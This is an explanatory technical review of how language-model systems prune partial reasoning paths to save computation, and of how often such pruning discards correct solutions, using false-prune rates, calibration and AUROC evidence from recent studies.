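# Early abandonment of model reasoning paths and the loss of correct but unusual solutions

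## How and why a model's reasoning is cut short

Path pruning saves computation when a language model works on a hard problem. The system starts many attempts in parallel, scores them before they finish, and stops the ones with low scores. Each attempt is a path, which runs from its first token (a word or piece of a word) or action to its final answer. A prefix is the part of a path produced so far, and a check is a point at which the system scores a path and may stop it. In the strict sense, pruning means stopping a path before its end because its score is low, and not returning to it.

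The scores are imperfect, so pruning discards some paths that would have reached a correct answer. Medical statisticians face a similar problem when they stop a clinical trial early because the treatment looks unlikely to show a benefit. Both cases raise the questions of how many would-be successes the rule discards and whether it discards some kinds more often than others.

### Many paths, one answer

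A language model writes one token at a time, drawing each at random from a probability distribution. Two runs on the same problem therefore diverge and may end in different answers, especially when the model writes thousands of tokens of reasoning first. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways to use more computation on a problem: lengthening a single path, finishing many paths and combining them, or moving computation among unfinished paths. Pruning belongs to the third, though most pruning systems also combine the paths they finish.

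The usual way to combine finished paths is to count their answers and return the most frequent one. Researchers mostly call this majority voting or self-consistency, but Hariri and colleagues prefer "plurality voting" because the winning answer may have less than half the votes. In best-of-N selection, a scoring model rates N finished paths and the system returns the highest-rated one. Weighted voting combines the two methods by giving more weight to the votes of paths with higher scores.

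Voting helps only when the model reaches the right answer more often than any single wrong one. *Early Signals, Strong Decisions* (Ren, Rosenfeld and Thompson, 2026) gives a formula for this. In a plain vote, let a path count +1 if it gives the right answer, −1 if it gives the most popular wrong answer and 0 otherwise, and let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of that count. With M independent paths, the probability that the vote is right is roughly Φ(√M · μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose 40% of paths reach the right answer and 30% reach the most common wrong one. Then 16 paths give a correct vote a little over two thirds of the time, and 256 paths about 97% of the time. If the two percentages are swapped, adding paths makes the vote less likely to be right. A lone correct path is then outvoted, and is useful only if its answer can be checked, for example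 by running a program against tests or verifying a proof by computer.

Running many reasoning paths for each question takes a lot of computing time and money. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that voting raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 68% to 82% on the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. This took 511 extra paths per question and 100 million extra tokens. *Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that one Nvidia B300 chip takes several hours to finish 512 paths of the same model on a single AIME problem. *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning* (Bi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a cost of nearly $6 per query.

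Limited memory is a large part of why reasoning paths are cut short. For every running path, the chip stores a key-value cache, the intermediate results that let the model avoid reprocessing its own text, and this cache grows with each token. When memory fills up, ordinary serving software pauses some paths and rebuilds them later. In *Hidden States as Early Signals*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that this waiting took up about 40% of the time needed to produce a path in one test. They also found that wrong paths on one AIME problem were longer than correct ones, averaging 42,500 tokens against 35,300. Dropping wrong paths would therefore save a disproportionate share of the computation, if they could be identified early.

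### From a single check to repeated ones

The standard test used by Bi and colleagues shows pruning in its simplest form. The model starts 64 paths and pauses each at 2,048 tokens. A scorer rates each of these prefixes from 0 to 1. The system resumes the eight highest-scoring prefixes, deletes the other 56, and takes a vote among the eight finished paths. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024 problems, running all 64 paths to the end took about 782,000 tokens per question. Pruning reduced this to 204,000, of which 131,000 went into the 64 prefixes. The 56 deleted prefixes therefore accounted for more than half of the tokens used with pruning.

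A designer can also use the tokens saved by stopping some paths early to start more paths. Ren and colleagues fix the total number of tokens at B. If a full path has T tokens, a prefix has k, and the system finishes a share α of the prefixes, it finishes αB / (k + α(T − k)) paths. They score the first 4,096 tokens, about 22% of a Qwen3-8B path, and finish the 30% of paths with the best scores. With the same total number of tokens, this method starts 2.2 times as many paths as plain sampling and finishes about two thirds as many.

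Beam search repeats the check at every reasoning step. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026) describes it as alternating expansion and pruning. The system holds k prefixes, has the model write n candidate next steps for each, scores all the candidates, and keeps the best k. With k and n both equal to four, it drops 12 of 16 candidates at each step, and a correct line of reasoning has to be among the four kept every time. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) also tried a more careful variant called lookahead search, in which the model runs each candidate a few steps further before the system decides, which takes more computation per decision.

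Other designs decide faster. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) describes a system that, when it will keep only one candidate at a step, accepts the first to receive the maximum score of 1.0 and drops the remaining candidates without scoring them. With a small model on olympiad problems, a large fraction of steps received that maximum. If several candidates would have scored 1.0, the system keeps whichever it scored first.

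Yang and colleagues apply beam search to long paths already under way. At intervals, their system stops the lowest-scoring paths and starts the same number of new branches from the highest-scoring prefixes. They argue that pruning alone leaves the chip increasingly idle and hardly changes the mix of answers. Branching changes the mix a great deal. On one hard problem, 87.5% of 64 continuations from the top-ranked prefix were correct, against 6.2% of independent paths. However, the surviving paths share ancestors, and Yang and colleagues warn that committing too heavily to a single prefix can lead to confident wrong answers.

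*Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) introduced speculative rejection, which instead shrinks the batch during generation. It starts with far more responses than the chip could finish, such as 5,000. Just before memory runs out, a reward model scores all the partial responses, and the system stops a fixed fraction of them, those with the lowest scores. If the fraction is one half, 5,000 responses become 2,500, then 1,250. The rest continue until memory is nearly full again, and the process repeats until the remaining responses are finished. The system returns the finished response with the highest final score.

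Sun and colleagues illustrate the idea with 1,000 responses to one prompt, scored after 256 tokens. Stopping every response that scored below the eventual winner at that point would have saved about 85% of the tokens and kept the winner. In practice, nobody knows the winner's early score in advance, so the algorithm has to use an estimated cutoff. It is also designed to keep the response with the highest reward score, which measures qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, so the response it keeps may not be correct.

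### Where the scores come from

Ideally, a check would measure a prefix's completion value, which is the probability that the model reaches a correct answer by continuing from there. Finishing the same prefix many times and counting the successes would estimate this directly, but doing so at every check would take more compute than pruning saves. Systems therefore use a value estimate, an approximation that takes less compute.

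Some stand-ins are separate models that read the text. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) contrasts two ways to train them. An outcome reward model is trained on finished paths marked right or wrong and gives the whole path one score. A process reward model is trained on marks for individual steps, and the system combines its step scores. An outcome value model applies outcome training to prefixes and predicts whether the path will end correctly, which is the quantity that pruning needs. This differs from whether a step is sound, since a sound step can lead into a dead end and a later step can repair a bad one. In practice, the names are not always used this way. The process reward model in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, for example, estimates the reward still to come.

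*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that human labels for individual reasoning steps are reliable but expensive. Its method trains a model to judge each step and then the outcome, and rewards it only for judging the outcome correctly.

Token confidence can be computed without an extra model. Fu and colleagues define it at each position as −(1/k) Σ log P(j), summed over the k most probable next tokens. When one token has nearly all the probability, the others have tiny probabilities with large negative logarithms, so the measure is high. The system averages it over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and stops a path when the average falls below a threshold.

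The remaining source is the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes to produce each token. Liang and colleagues train a probe, a two-layer network, on the activations at each paragraph break. They label every step in a path good or bad according to whether the path was correct. This takes little work, but it trains the probe to rate sound early steps as bad when the path later failed. Bi and colleagues label more carefully. They complete each training prefix 32 times and train a small module to predict the share of correct completions from the cached prefix. They left out problems the model nearly always solved and those it solved fewer than 4 times in 32, so the module was not trained on the problems where correct paths are rarest.

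Bi and colleagues classify all these signals by whether they come from inside or outside the reasoning model and whether they are shaped by training or computed by a fixed formula.

| | Fixed formula | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| External (text, or a separate model) | Similarity between texts | Process reward models and other trained judges |
| Internal (probabilities, activations) | Token confidence, as in Fu and colleagues | The module of Bi and colleagues |

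Methods that are both internal and learned have been described as almost unexplored, but the probe of Liang and colleagues is also one of them. With a model of 7 billion parameters, one check took 1.13 seconds with an external judge and 0.20 seconds with the internal module. Methods may also differ in what they penalise. Fu and colleagues associate repeated low-confidence words such as "wait" and "however" with later errors. In the examples that Bi and colleagues examined, the module attended to markers of self-correction in the paths it scored highly. A path that includes self-correction might therefore score low on Fu and colleagues' signal and high on the module's.

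### Paths that look bad, settled or redundant

Authors use "pruning" and "early stopping" for three different things. Pruning in the strict sense means stopping a reasoning path because it looks likely to fail and leaving its answer out of the vote.

A system may instead stop reasoning once its answer has settled, and use that answer. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, insert the end-of-reasoning marker after each sentence to see what the model would answer at that point. On a word problem about record sales, their model first answers 1,000, then 8,800, and then 8,000 every time while it continues double-checking. Their rule stops the path after a set number of identical answers in a row. The answer typically settled about 80% of the way through the reasoning on grade-school mathematics and about 90% on AIME problems. Ehab, El Gadarri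 and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Pruner*, weigh the chance of being right now against what further reasoning would add, minus a penalty for the tokens it would use. Despite its name, the method does not prune in the sense used here. It typically errs by answering too early, whereas pruning errs by keeping a correct answer from ever appearing.

The third method removes near-duplicate paths. *Slim-SC* (2025) compares the thoughts in different paths and, when two are very similar, stops one of the two paths without checking whether either is right. Liang and colleagues object that several valid paths can reach the same correct answer, and that similar wording does not make a path redundant. When the final answer is chosen by vote, removing a correct duplicate also removes a vote for the correct answer.

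### Settings that decide which paths survive

Two systems with the same scorer can lose quite different paths, depending largely on when they check. Ren and colleagues found that the confidence signal grows slowly and is close to zero over the first 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, so they wait until about 4,000. Bi and colleagues check at 2,048 tokens with a learned signal. Speculative rejection and the system of Liang and colleagues check when memory is full, so a path they drop might survive on a chip with more memory.

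The share of prefixes to keep depends on the task. Bi and colleagues fitted a formula to results from their smallest model on two benchmarks. The formula gives a share of about 10% for a setting with paths of about 8,650 tokens and about 30% for one with paths of 12,000 tokens, even though the second setting has a longer prefix and a larger budget. When solutions are long, an early prefix is a small part of the whole, so there is more reason to be cautious about discarding paths.

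A system can also stop paths by rank or by a fixed threshold. Keeping the top eight of 64 paths stops the other 56, whatever their quality. If 20 of the 64 would have ended correctly, even a perfect scorer would discard 12 of them. With a threshold, the number of survivors can vary. Fu and colleagues set a new threshold for each question by first running 16 paths to the end. In their strict version, a path continues only if its confidence matches that of the top 10% of those paths; in their lenient version, it only has to match the top 90%. A path's survival therefore depends on whether the 16 warm-up paths were typical, rather than on how it ranks against the other paths.

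Stopped paths also differ in whether they can be recovered. Serving software that pauses a path for lack of memory resumes it later. Best-first search, which always extends the highest-scoring prefix, keeps the others available. Pruning deletes them, which is how Liang and colleagues eliminate the waiting time. Hariri and colleagues point out that once a search has pruned every prefix of a correct path, no later computation can recover it. They call a check sound if failing it guarantees that no continuation can succeed, as when an agent has already taken an irreversible step that the task forbids. Pruning is safe only if the check is sound, and learned scores generally don't provide that guarantee.

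## What counts as wrongly discarding a path

Pruning wrongly discards a path if the path would have ended correctly. But the ending isn't fixed when the path is stopped, because the model draws each token at random. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, cut reasoning paths short at various points and had two small models try several times to finish them. In 148 cases, one to three of the first four attempts succeeded. After eight attempts, 55 of those cases had three to five successes. Stopping a path at such a point discards roughly an even chance of a correct answer.

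### Three meanings of "would have been correct"

One option is to judge a stopped path by a single continuation. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a way to identify that continuation exactly. It treats sampling as adding random noise to each token's score and picking the token with the highest total. If the system stores the noise and reuses it, the stopped path has one definite ending. More simply, researchers usually run every path to the end, record its scores at the checks, and work out afterwards which paths the rule would have stopped.

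Another option is to use the completion value, which is the average share of continuations from a prefix that end correctly. Over many paths, this gives about the same count of losses as checking a single continuation of each. Among 1,000 discarded prefixes with a completion value of 0.05, about 50 would have ended correctly. For a single decision, the completion value is the better guide, because one continuation may succeed or fail by luck.

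A looser standard is whether any continuation succeeds. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) counts a prefix as valid if at least one of 4 or 16 sampled completions is correct, depending on the benchmark. If each completion has a 5% chance of being correct, the prefix passes the 4-sample test 19% of the time and the 16-sample test 56% of the time. Studies that use different standards can therefore report very different losses for the same pruning rule.

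Completion value also depends on which model continues the path and how many tokens it can use. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026), a reward model trained on sampled completions gave a low score to a step that correctly converts 212 in base three to 23, because the model that wrote the completions was unreliable. Some of Bulut's problems looked unsolvable from a short prefix when the model had about 1,000 tokens left, but the same model solved them from the first 16 tokens when it had 4,096.

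### The false-prune rate and why calibration does not limit it

Suppose a scorer knows the exact completion value of 1,000 prefixes. For 900 of them it is 0.05 and for the other 100 it is 0.6. The system prunes every prefix below 0.1. On average, the results are:

| | Pruned | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would end correctly | 45 | 60 | 105 |
| Would end wrongly | 855 | 40 | 895 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

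The false-prune rate is the share of would-be correct paths that the system stops, here 45 of 105, or 43%. Success recall is the remaining 57%. The false-prune rate is easily confused with the share of pruned paths that would have been correct, which is 45 of 900, or 5%. A designer who looked only at the 5% might think the rule almost harmless.

When there are several checks, a correct path has to pass all of them. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) defines the false alarm rate as the probability that a path that would succeed gets flagged at any step, however long it runs. Research on reward models mostly calls the same mistake a false negative, because the scorer has failed to recognise a correct path. In that usage, a false positive is a wrong path or step that the scorer accepts.

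The scorer in the table is perfectly calibrated. For example, exactly 5% of the prefixes it scores at 0.05 would succeed. The rule still loses 43% of the successes. Calibration only ensures that each score matches the true chance of success. The false-prune rate, which is the share of successful prefixes that get a low score, also depends on how many prefixes get each score. Low-scoring prefixes are so common here that they account for almost half of all successes, even though each is unlikely to succeed.

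Calibration does give a weak limit on the false-prune rate. If the system prunes only paths that score below a threshold c, the rate is at most c times the share of paths pruned, divided by the share of all paths that would succeed. In the example, this is 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.105, or 86%. The limit disappears on hard problems. If every prefix has a completion value of 0.05, the same rule prunes them all, including every path that would have succeeded.

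Sadhuka and colleagues tested this with real scorers. They recalibrated the scores and stopped any path whose score fell below the error rate they were willing to accept, but the share of successful paths stopped still exceeded that rate. With uncalibrated scores on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, a target of 40% led to 60% of successful paths being stopped. Keeping to a target requires a threshold based on the scores of paths known to have succeeded.

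Process reward models are often badly calibrated, and *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) reports that they tend to overestimate the chance of success. Correcting this can increase the false-prune rate, because lower scores put more prefixes below a fixed threshold, including some that would have succeeded. If the system instead keeps a fixed number of top-ranked prefixes, lowering all the scores without changing their order doesn't affect which prefixes it keeps.

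A false-prune rate of 43% may be acceptable. The rule in the table lets only a tenth of the paths finish but keeps more than half of the successes, and the system can use the saved tokens for new paths. Whether the rate is acceptable depends largely on which problems the lost successes belonged to.

### Losing a correct path, the best-scored path or every correct path

The damage from pruning depends on how the system chooses its final answer. If the paths vote, pruning a correct one removes one vote for the right answer, which matters little if wrong paths disappear at least as fast. In best-of-N selection and speculative rejection, pruning matters only if it removes the path that would have received the highest final score. If that path is wrong, removing it could even help.

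If a system can check answers reliably, it needs to keep only one correct path per problem. The relevant measure is then coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished path is correct. Pruning reduces coverage only when it removes every correct path for a problem. Yu and colleagues examined failed searches guided by an outcome value model and found that in 77–89% of them, the scorer discarded every available valid prefix at some step.

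A system can lose the best path even when its completion values are exact. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows this with random strings of zeros and ones, where a prefix's value is its average final reward. Take strings of 20 digits. A string that starts with 1 always gets a reward of 1/512. A string that starts with 0 gets a reward of 1 if its last ten digits are all 0, and nothing otherwise. Early on, a prefix starting with 0 has an average reward of 1/1,024, half that of a prefix starting with 1. Beam search that keeps 512 or fewer prefixes therefore drops every string that starts with 0, and its final reward is 1/512. Sampling strings in proportion to their reward would give at least 1/3 on average.

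This example relies on graded rewards. When answers are either right or wrong, at least one possible next step has a completion value no lower than the current prefix's. A system that knew the exact values and examined every next step would always reach a correct answer if there was one, but real systems sample only a few next steps and estimate their values.

### How a pooled rate hides lost problems

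A false-prune rate pooled over a whole benchmark mostly reflects the problems with many correct paths. Suppose a system attempts 100 problems, starting 16 correct paths on each of 80 easier problems and only one on each of 20 harder ones. The easier problems then account for 1,280 of the 1,300 correct paths. If pruning removes each correct path independently with a probability of 10%, the system will almost certainly keep at least one correct path on every easier problem, but it will lose the only correct path on about two of the harder ones.

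If pruning removes 50% of the correct paths on the harder problems and still 10% on the others, it loses 10 paths on the harder problems and 128 on the easier ones. The pooled rate rises only to 138 of 1,300, or 10.6%, but the system loses ten problems instead of two. Averaging the rates by problem would show a larger increase, from 10% to 18%.

These calculations assume that errors on the same problem are independent. At the other extreme, a scorer might reject all the correct paths on 10% of problems and none on the rest. The pooled rate is again about 10%, but the system now loses eight of the easier problems as well as two of the harder ones.

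| How pruning loses correct paths | Pooled false-prune rate | Problems lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% everywhere, independently | 10% | About 2 |
| 50% on the 20 harder problems, 10% elsewhere | 10.6% | About 10 |
| All or none on each problem, 10% on average | About 10% | About 10 |

Evidence exists for both kinds of harm. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge finished solutions to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. As problems became harder, the models recognised correct solutions less often, but their ability to spot wrong ones showed no clear trend. The models therefore rejected correct solutions most often where such solutions were already scarce. The study did not test prefixes, but a prefix gives a scorer less information than a finished solution does.

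Zhou and colleagues also found a likely cause of correlated errors. The judging models often solved the problem themselves and compared answers. In the hard set, 39.1% of wrongful rejections involved a mistake in the judge's own solution. A judge that tends to repeat its mistake will reject every correct path on that problem, so starting more paths won't help much. Beam search adds another source of correlation, because many later paths may descend from one prefix, and discarding that prefix removes them all.

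Pooling paths from different questions can also make a scorer look better than it is. Researchers often report AUROC, the probability that a scorer ranks a random correct path above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), about 99% of these correct-wrong pairs came from different questions. One confidence score ranked those pairs correctly 80% of the time, but only 58% of the time when both paths answered the same question.

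*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a predictor based only on an agent's failure rate on each task achieved a pooled AUROC of 0.945 but exactly 0.5 within tasks. A system that pruned with this predictor and one threshold for all tasks would stop every path on the hardest tasks and none on the easiest, which is about the worst pattern for coverage.

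### Do lost correct paths only slow the search?

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty et al., 2026) argues that false positives do more damage than false negatives, because accepting a wrong step steers the search towards a wrong answer, while rejecting a correct one mainly slows it. In the paper's tests on PRMBench, a benchmark of labelled reasoning steps, the reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 95% of correct steps but also 69% of wrong ones.

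They call this tendency overcredit and trace it partly to training data. In PRM800K, a widely used set of labelled steps, 73% of steps are correct but only 14% of whole solutions are. Even failed solutions contain many correct steps, so a model trained on this data becomes biased toward judging steps correct. The reward model GenPRM-7B did not show this bias in the same comparison. It accepted only 52% of correct steps and rejected 74% of wrong ones.

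The theoretical argument concerns best-of-N selection with a scorer that either accepts or rejects each finished path. Let p be the share of paths that are correct, α the false-positive rate and β the false-negative rate. As the number of paths grows, the chance that the selected path is correct approaches

p(1 − β) / [p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α].

If the scorer never rejects a correct path (β = 0) but accepts some wrong ones (α > 0), the chance of success stays below 1 however many paths the system runs. For example, if 20% of paths are correct and the scorer accepts half of the wrong ones, the chance of success cannot exceed one third. If the scorer accepts no wrong paths (α = 0) and rejects only some of the correct ones (β < 1), the chance of success after N paths is approximately 1 − (1 − p(1 − β))^N, where p is the share of paths that are correct. This approaches 1 as N grows. A scorer that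 accepts no wrong paths but rejects half of the correct ones therefore needs a little over twice as many paths to reach the same chance of success as one that rejects none.

The proof treats the two types of error separately, but real scorers make both. Suppose the scorer in the example with a ceiling of one third also rejects half of the correct paths. The formula then gives a ceiling of 20%, which is no better than choosing at random. So false negatives also lower the ceiling when false positives are present.

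Agrawal and colleagues propose a training method, PRISM, that teaches a reward model to rank correct steps above wrong ones. It cut the false-positive rate on PRMBench from 69% to 47% but raised the false-negative rate from 4.3% to 12.7%. Accuracy on their benchmarks still improved with both best-of-N selection and beam search, even though beam search prunes paths permanently. The higher false-negative rate could do more harm in a system that stops a path at the first rejected step. If errors were independent, a correct ten-step path would survive 65% of the time with the original model and 26% with PRISM.

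Permanent pruning also conflicts with the proof's other assumptions, that there is an unlimited supply of independent paths and that the false-negative rate is below 1. A system that starts 64 paths may have only one correct path, so a single false negative can lose the solution. The false-negative rate can also be 1 on some problems even when the average is low. If the scorer rejects every correct path on 10% of problems and none on the rest, the average rate is only 10%, but false negatives cap coverage at 90% however many paths the system runs.

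Starting over can make up for some of the loss. Bulut examined 13 long prefixes from which one small model, Ministral-3 3B, usually reached the answer. Continuing the prefix beat starting over in all nine cases where the total token budgets matched exactly. But with the largest budget tested, new attempts succeeded at least 75% of the time on 11 of the 13 problems. For this model, abandoning a good prefix mostly meant using more tokens, which supports Agrawal and colleagues. The other model, Gemma-4 E4B, solved only 10–12% of a comparable set of problems from scratch, whatever the budget. If a model like that found a good prefix on a hard problem and abandoned it, a restart might not find another.

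Search also tolerates wrongful rejections better when they are not final. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) proves that a search stays efficient if it wrongly rejects each correct step only a limited number of times and each rejection only makes the step less likely. Pruning a step reduces its probability to zero at once. *EviTrack* (2026) studies cases where the evidence that distinguishes competing hypotheses arrives late. Pruning across all hypotheses at every step, or every five steps, prevented the system from recovering the correct one when the evidence arrived. Without that pruning, recovery was almost perfect.

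Rohatgi and colleagues show how small scoring errors build up when a system cannot undo a step. In their example, a model writes strings of the letters a, b and c, and any string without a c is correct. The scorer slightly overrates prefixes that end in a. Every string the system produces is still correct, but those with many b's become too rare, and the distortion grows with the square root of the length. Their method, VGB, can delete the latest step as well as add a new one. It removes the distortion if it can score finished answers exactly and its estimates for prefixes are off by at most a fixed factor, but it needs many more steps.

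The final check also affects whether false positives are the greater danger. If the system chooses its answer with the same imperfect scorer, it can select a convincing wrong path, as Agrawal and colleagues warn. If it can run tests or verify a proof, a surviving wrong path wastes computation but does not become the answer. Losing the only correct path, however, leaves the problem unsolved unless the system starts again and finds another.

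## How well early scores predict the outcome

The number of correct paths that a pruning rule discards depends largely on how well the start of a path predicts its outcome. Published estimates differ widely. Some researchers forecast the result from a handful of tokens, while others find almost no signal halfway through the path. The studies also predict different things, such as the later score of a reasoning step, the outcome of a single path or the difficulty of a question.

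### Scoring a step before the model finishes it

Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues (2025) argue directly for early scoring in *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling*. In ordinary beam search, a process reward model scores each candidate step after the language model has finished writing it. Their version scores each candidate after its first 32, 64 or 128 tokens and completes only the highest-scoring ones.

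They justify this with a toy model in which each token adds an independent random amount, with the same variance s², to the score. The early score is the sum over the first τ tokens, and the final score is the sum over all L tokens. The two sums share τ tokens, so their covariance is τs², while their variances are τs² and Ls². Their correlation is √(τ/L), which is 0.5 after a quarter of the tokens and reaches 0.8 only after 64%.

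The measured correlations exceeded 0.78 at 32 tokens and 0.9 at 64 tokens, then levelled off. In the toy model, however, a correlation of 0.78 at 32 tokens implies a step of only about 53 tokens, which would be finished before a check at 64. If the steps are that short, little of each one remains to be predicted when the early score is taken.

The correlations also compare early scores with the reward model's final score for one step, not with whether the path ends in a correct answer. If the reward model underrates a correct step both at 32 tokens and at the end of the step, the two scores agree, but the search still discards the path.

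Cheshmi and colleagues report that early rejection cut computation by a factor of 1.4 to 9 without reducing accuracy. Their detailed results are more mixed. These are the accuracies with 64 candidates, for two models of about 3 billion parameters:

| Model and benchmark | Full steps scored | Check at 32 tokens | Check at 64 | Check at 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH-500 | 51.4% | 47.2% | 51.2% | 51.3% |
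| Qwen, MATH-500 | 58.8% | 55.6% | 59.3% | 66.1% |
| Llama, SAT-MATH, smaller reward model | 45.6% | 44.1% | 44.6% | 39.5% |
| Qwen, SAT-MATH, smaller reward model | 51.0% | 51.3% | 53.9% | 55.1% |

Checking at 32 tokens often lowered accuracy, especially with few candidates. With four candidates, Llama's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 46.2% to 39.6%. The savings also varied, and checking Llama at 64 tokens with 64 candidates on that benchmark saved only about 9% of the computation. Qwen's accuracy often rose, which Cheshmi and colleagues attribute to rejected candidates making room for new ones. They acknowledge that many Qwen candidates look weak after 32 to 64 tokens even though some would eventually reach a correct solution.

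### A bound on losing the best candidate

Cheshmi and colleagues also offer a mathematical guarantee. With N candidates, they bound the probability of discarding the one with the best final score by

(N − 1) exp(−Δ²/4σ²).

Here Δ is the smallest gap between the best candidate's expected early score and any rival's, and σ measures the noise. The formula adds up the N − 1 rivals' individual chances of scoring above the best candidate because of noise.

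With 64 candidates, the bound is greater than 1, and so gives no information, when Δ is below about 4.1σ. It falls below 5% only when Δ exceeds about 5.3σ. Gaps that wide seem unlikely when one model writes all 64 candidates, because the runner-up will often be close to the best. The bound is also pessimistic because it counts the best candidate as lost if even one rival scores higher, although the search keeps several candidates. Actual losses could be much smaller, but the bound does not establish that.

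According to the paper's abstract, the risk falls exponentially with prefix length, but the formula has no length term. Length could enter through Δ and σ. In the toy model, the expected gap between two candidates grows in proportion to τ while the noise grows with √τ, so Δ²/σ² grows in proportion to τ, which produces the exponential decline. This works only if the better candidate scores higher per token, on average, from the beginning. The bound similarly assumes that the expected early scores already rank the candidates in the right order. It therefore doesn't cover good paths that start badly, which are the case that matters most here.

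The proof also has a gap. Cheshmi and colleagues write the final score as F = g(P) + η, where P is the early score, g is an increasing function and η is noise of size σ. Here σ measures how far final scores fall from what the early scores predict. But the proof compares the early scores of two candidates, and limiting η does not limit the noise in P. A later passage calls σ the noise per token, which is a third quantity. Assuming that the early scores themselves have independent noise, with tails no heavier than a bell curve's, would repair the argument, but the reported correlations do not test that assumption.

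### What AUROC measures

Most other studies predict whether a path will succeed and report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a random correct path scores higher than a random wrong one. A perfect ranking gives 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so a badly calibrated scorer can still have a high AUROC.

For pruning, the practical question is how many correct paths disappear along with the wrong ones. Suppose the scores of correct and wrong paths follow two bell curves of equal width, and a threshold stops half of the wrong paths. The losses are then:

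| AUROC | Correct paths stopped |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.60 | 36% |
| 0.70 | 23% |
| 0.85 | 7% |
| 0.95 | 1% |

Early in a path, even an ideal scorer may have a low AUROC, because the outcome is still uncertain. If half of all prefixes have a completion value of 0.7 and half have 0.3, a scorer that knows these values exactly has an AUROC of only 0.70. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) accounts for this in its training labels, which mark the first critical error that an agent never corrects and treat the prefix before it as valid, even though the run later fails.

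### Evidence that failure shows early

Some of the strongest results come from probes of a model's internal activations. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), a probe predicted success on MATH, a set of competition problems, with an AUROC of 0.84 after four tokens of reasoning. The probe's accuracy stayed similar for about 100 tokens. The four-token AUROC was 0.77 among easy problems alone and 0.72 among hard problems alone.

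In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for early signs of failure in agents, which act over several rounds instead of writing one long answer. They used TextCraft, a text game about crafting items from recipes, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Three models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters produced 800 runs each in both environments. After every round, a linear probe used the activations at the last token of the agent's action to predict whether the run would fail.

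In TextCraft, the probe's AUROC was 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B after a single round. The probe needed more rounds in WebShop, where its AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.59 after one round to 0.90 after three, and for Llama-3.2-3B stayed close to chance until after the second round. Ruan and colleagues used these probes in a rule that stops unpromising runs while limiting the share of successful runs it loses.

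A model's early confidence can also help predict whether its mathematical reasoning will reach a correct answer. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, repeatedly asked a model for its answer mid-reasoning and measured confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens. Correct paths usually reached high confidence well before they ended. Confidence also rose later on wrong paths, so early confidence distinguished correct paths from wrong ones better than late confidence did.

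A low value was harder to interpret, because a model that is still exploring may recover. Hosseini and colleagues therefore add up signs of instability over many steps, giving more weight to early ones, instead of stopping a path after one low reading. The total partly reflects length, since wrong paths averaged more than 25,000 tokens and correct ones 12,000.

### Evidence from long research tasks

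In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested five models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters on three sets of questions that require web research: BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-zh, and the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Each model attempted every question eight times, with up to 80 searches and page visits per attempt. At each step, the model output a rating of its own confidence from 0 to 100, and the researchers computed four other measures from its token probabilities.

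At the end of a run, stated confidence distinguished right from wrong answers with a mean AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no signal exceeded 0.60, and all were still below 0.70 when the run was 90% complete. Using the lowest confidence so far raised the halfway figure only to 0.62. Classifiers that combined five signals did no better than stated confidence alone.

If a system had pruned every run whose confidence was below 80 at the halfway point, it would have caught 62% of the failures. But only 68% of the pruned runs would have failed, compared with 62% of all runs. These averages imply that the system would also have pruned nearly half of the successful runs. At the end of the run, the same threshold flags about 4% of the successful runs.

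Li and colleagues blame what they call path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. In one successful run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for ambassadors, then for Nobel laureates, and then combined the clues. Its confidence fell from 70 to 55 over four searches. The search with the lowest confidence led to the right person, and confidence then rose to 95. A rule that stopped runs when confidence fell below 60 would have ended this one just before it succeeded.

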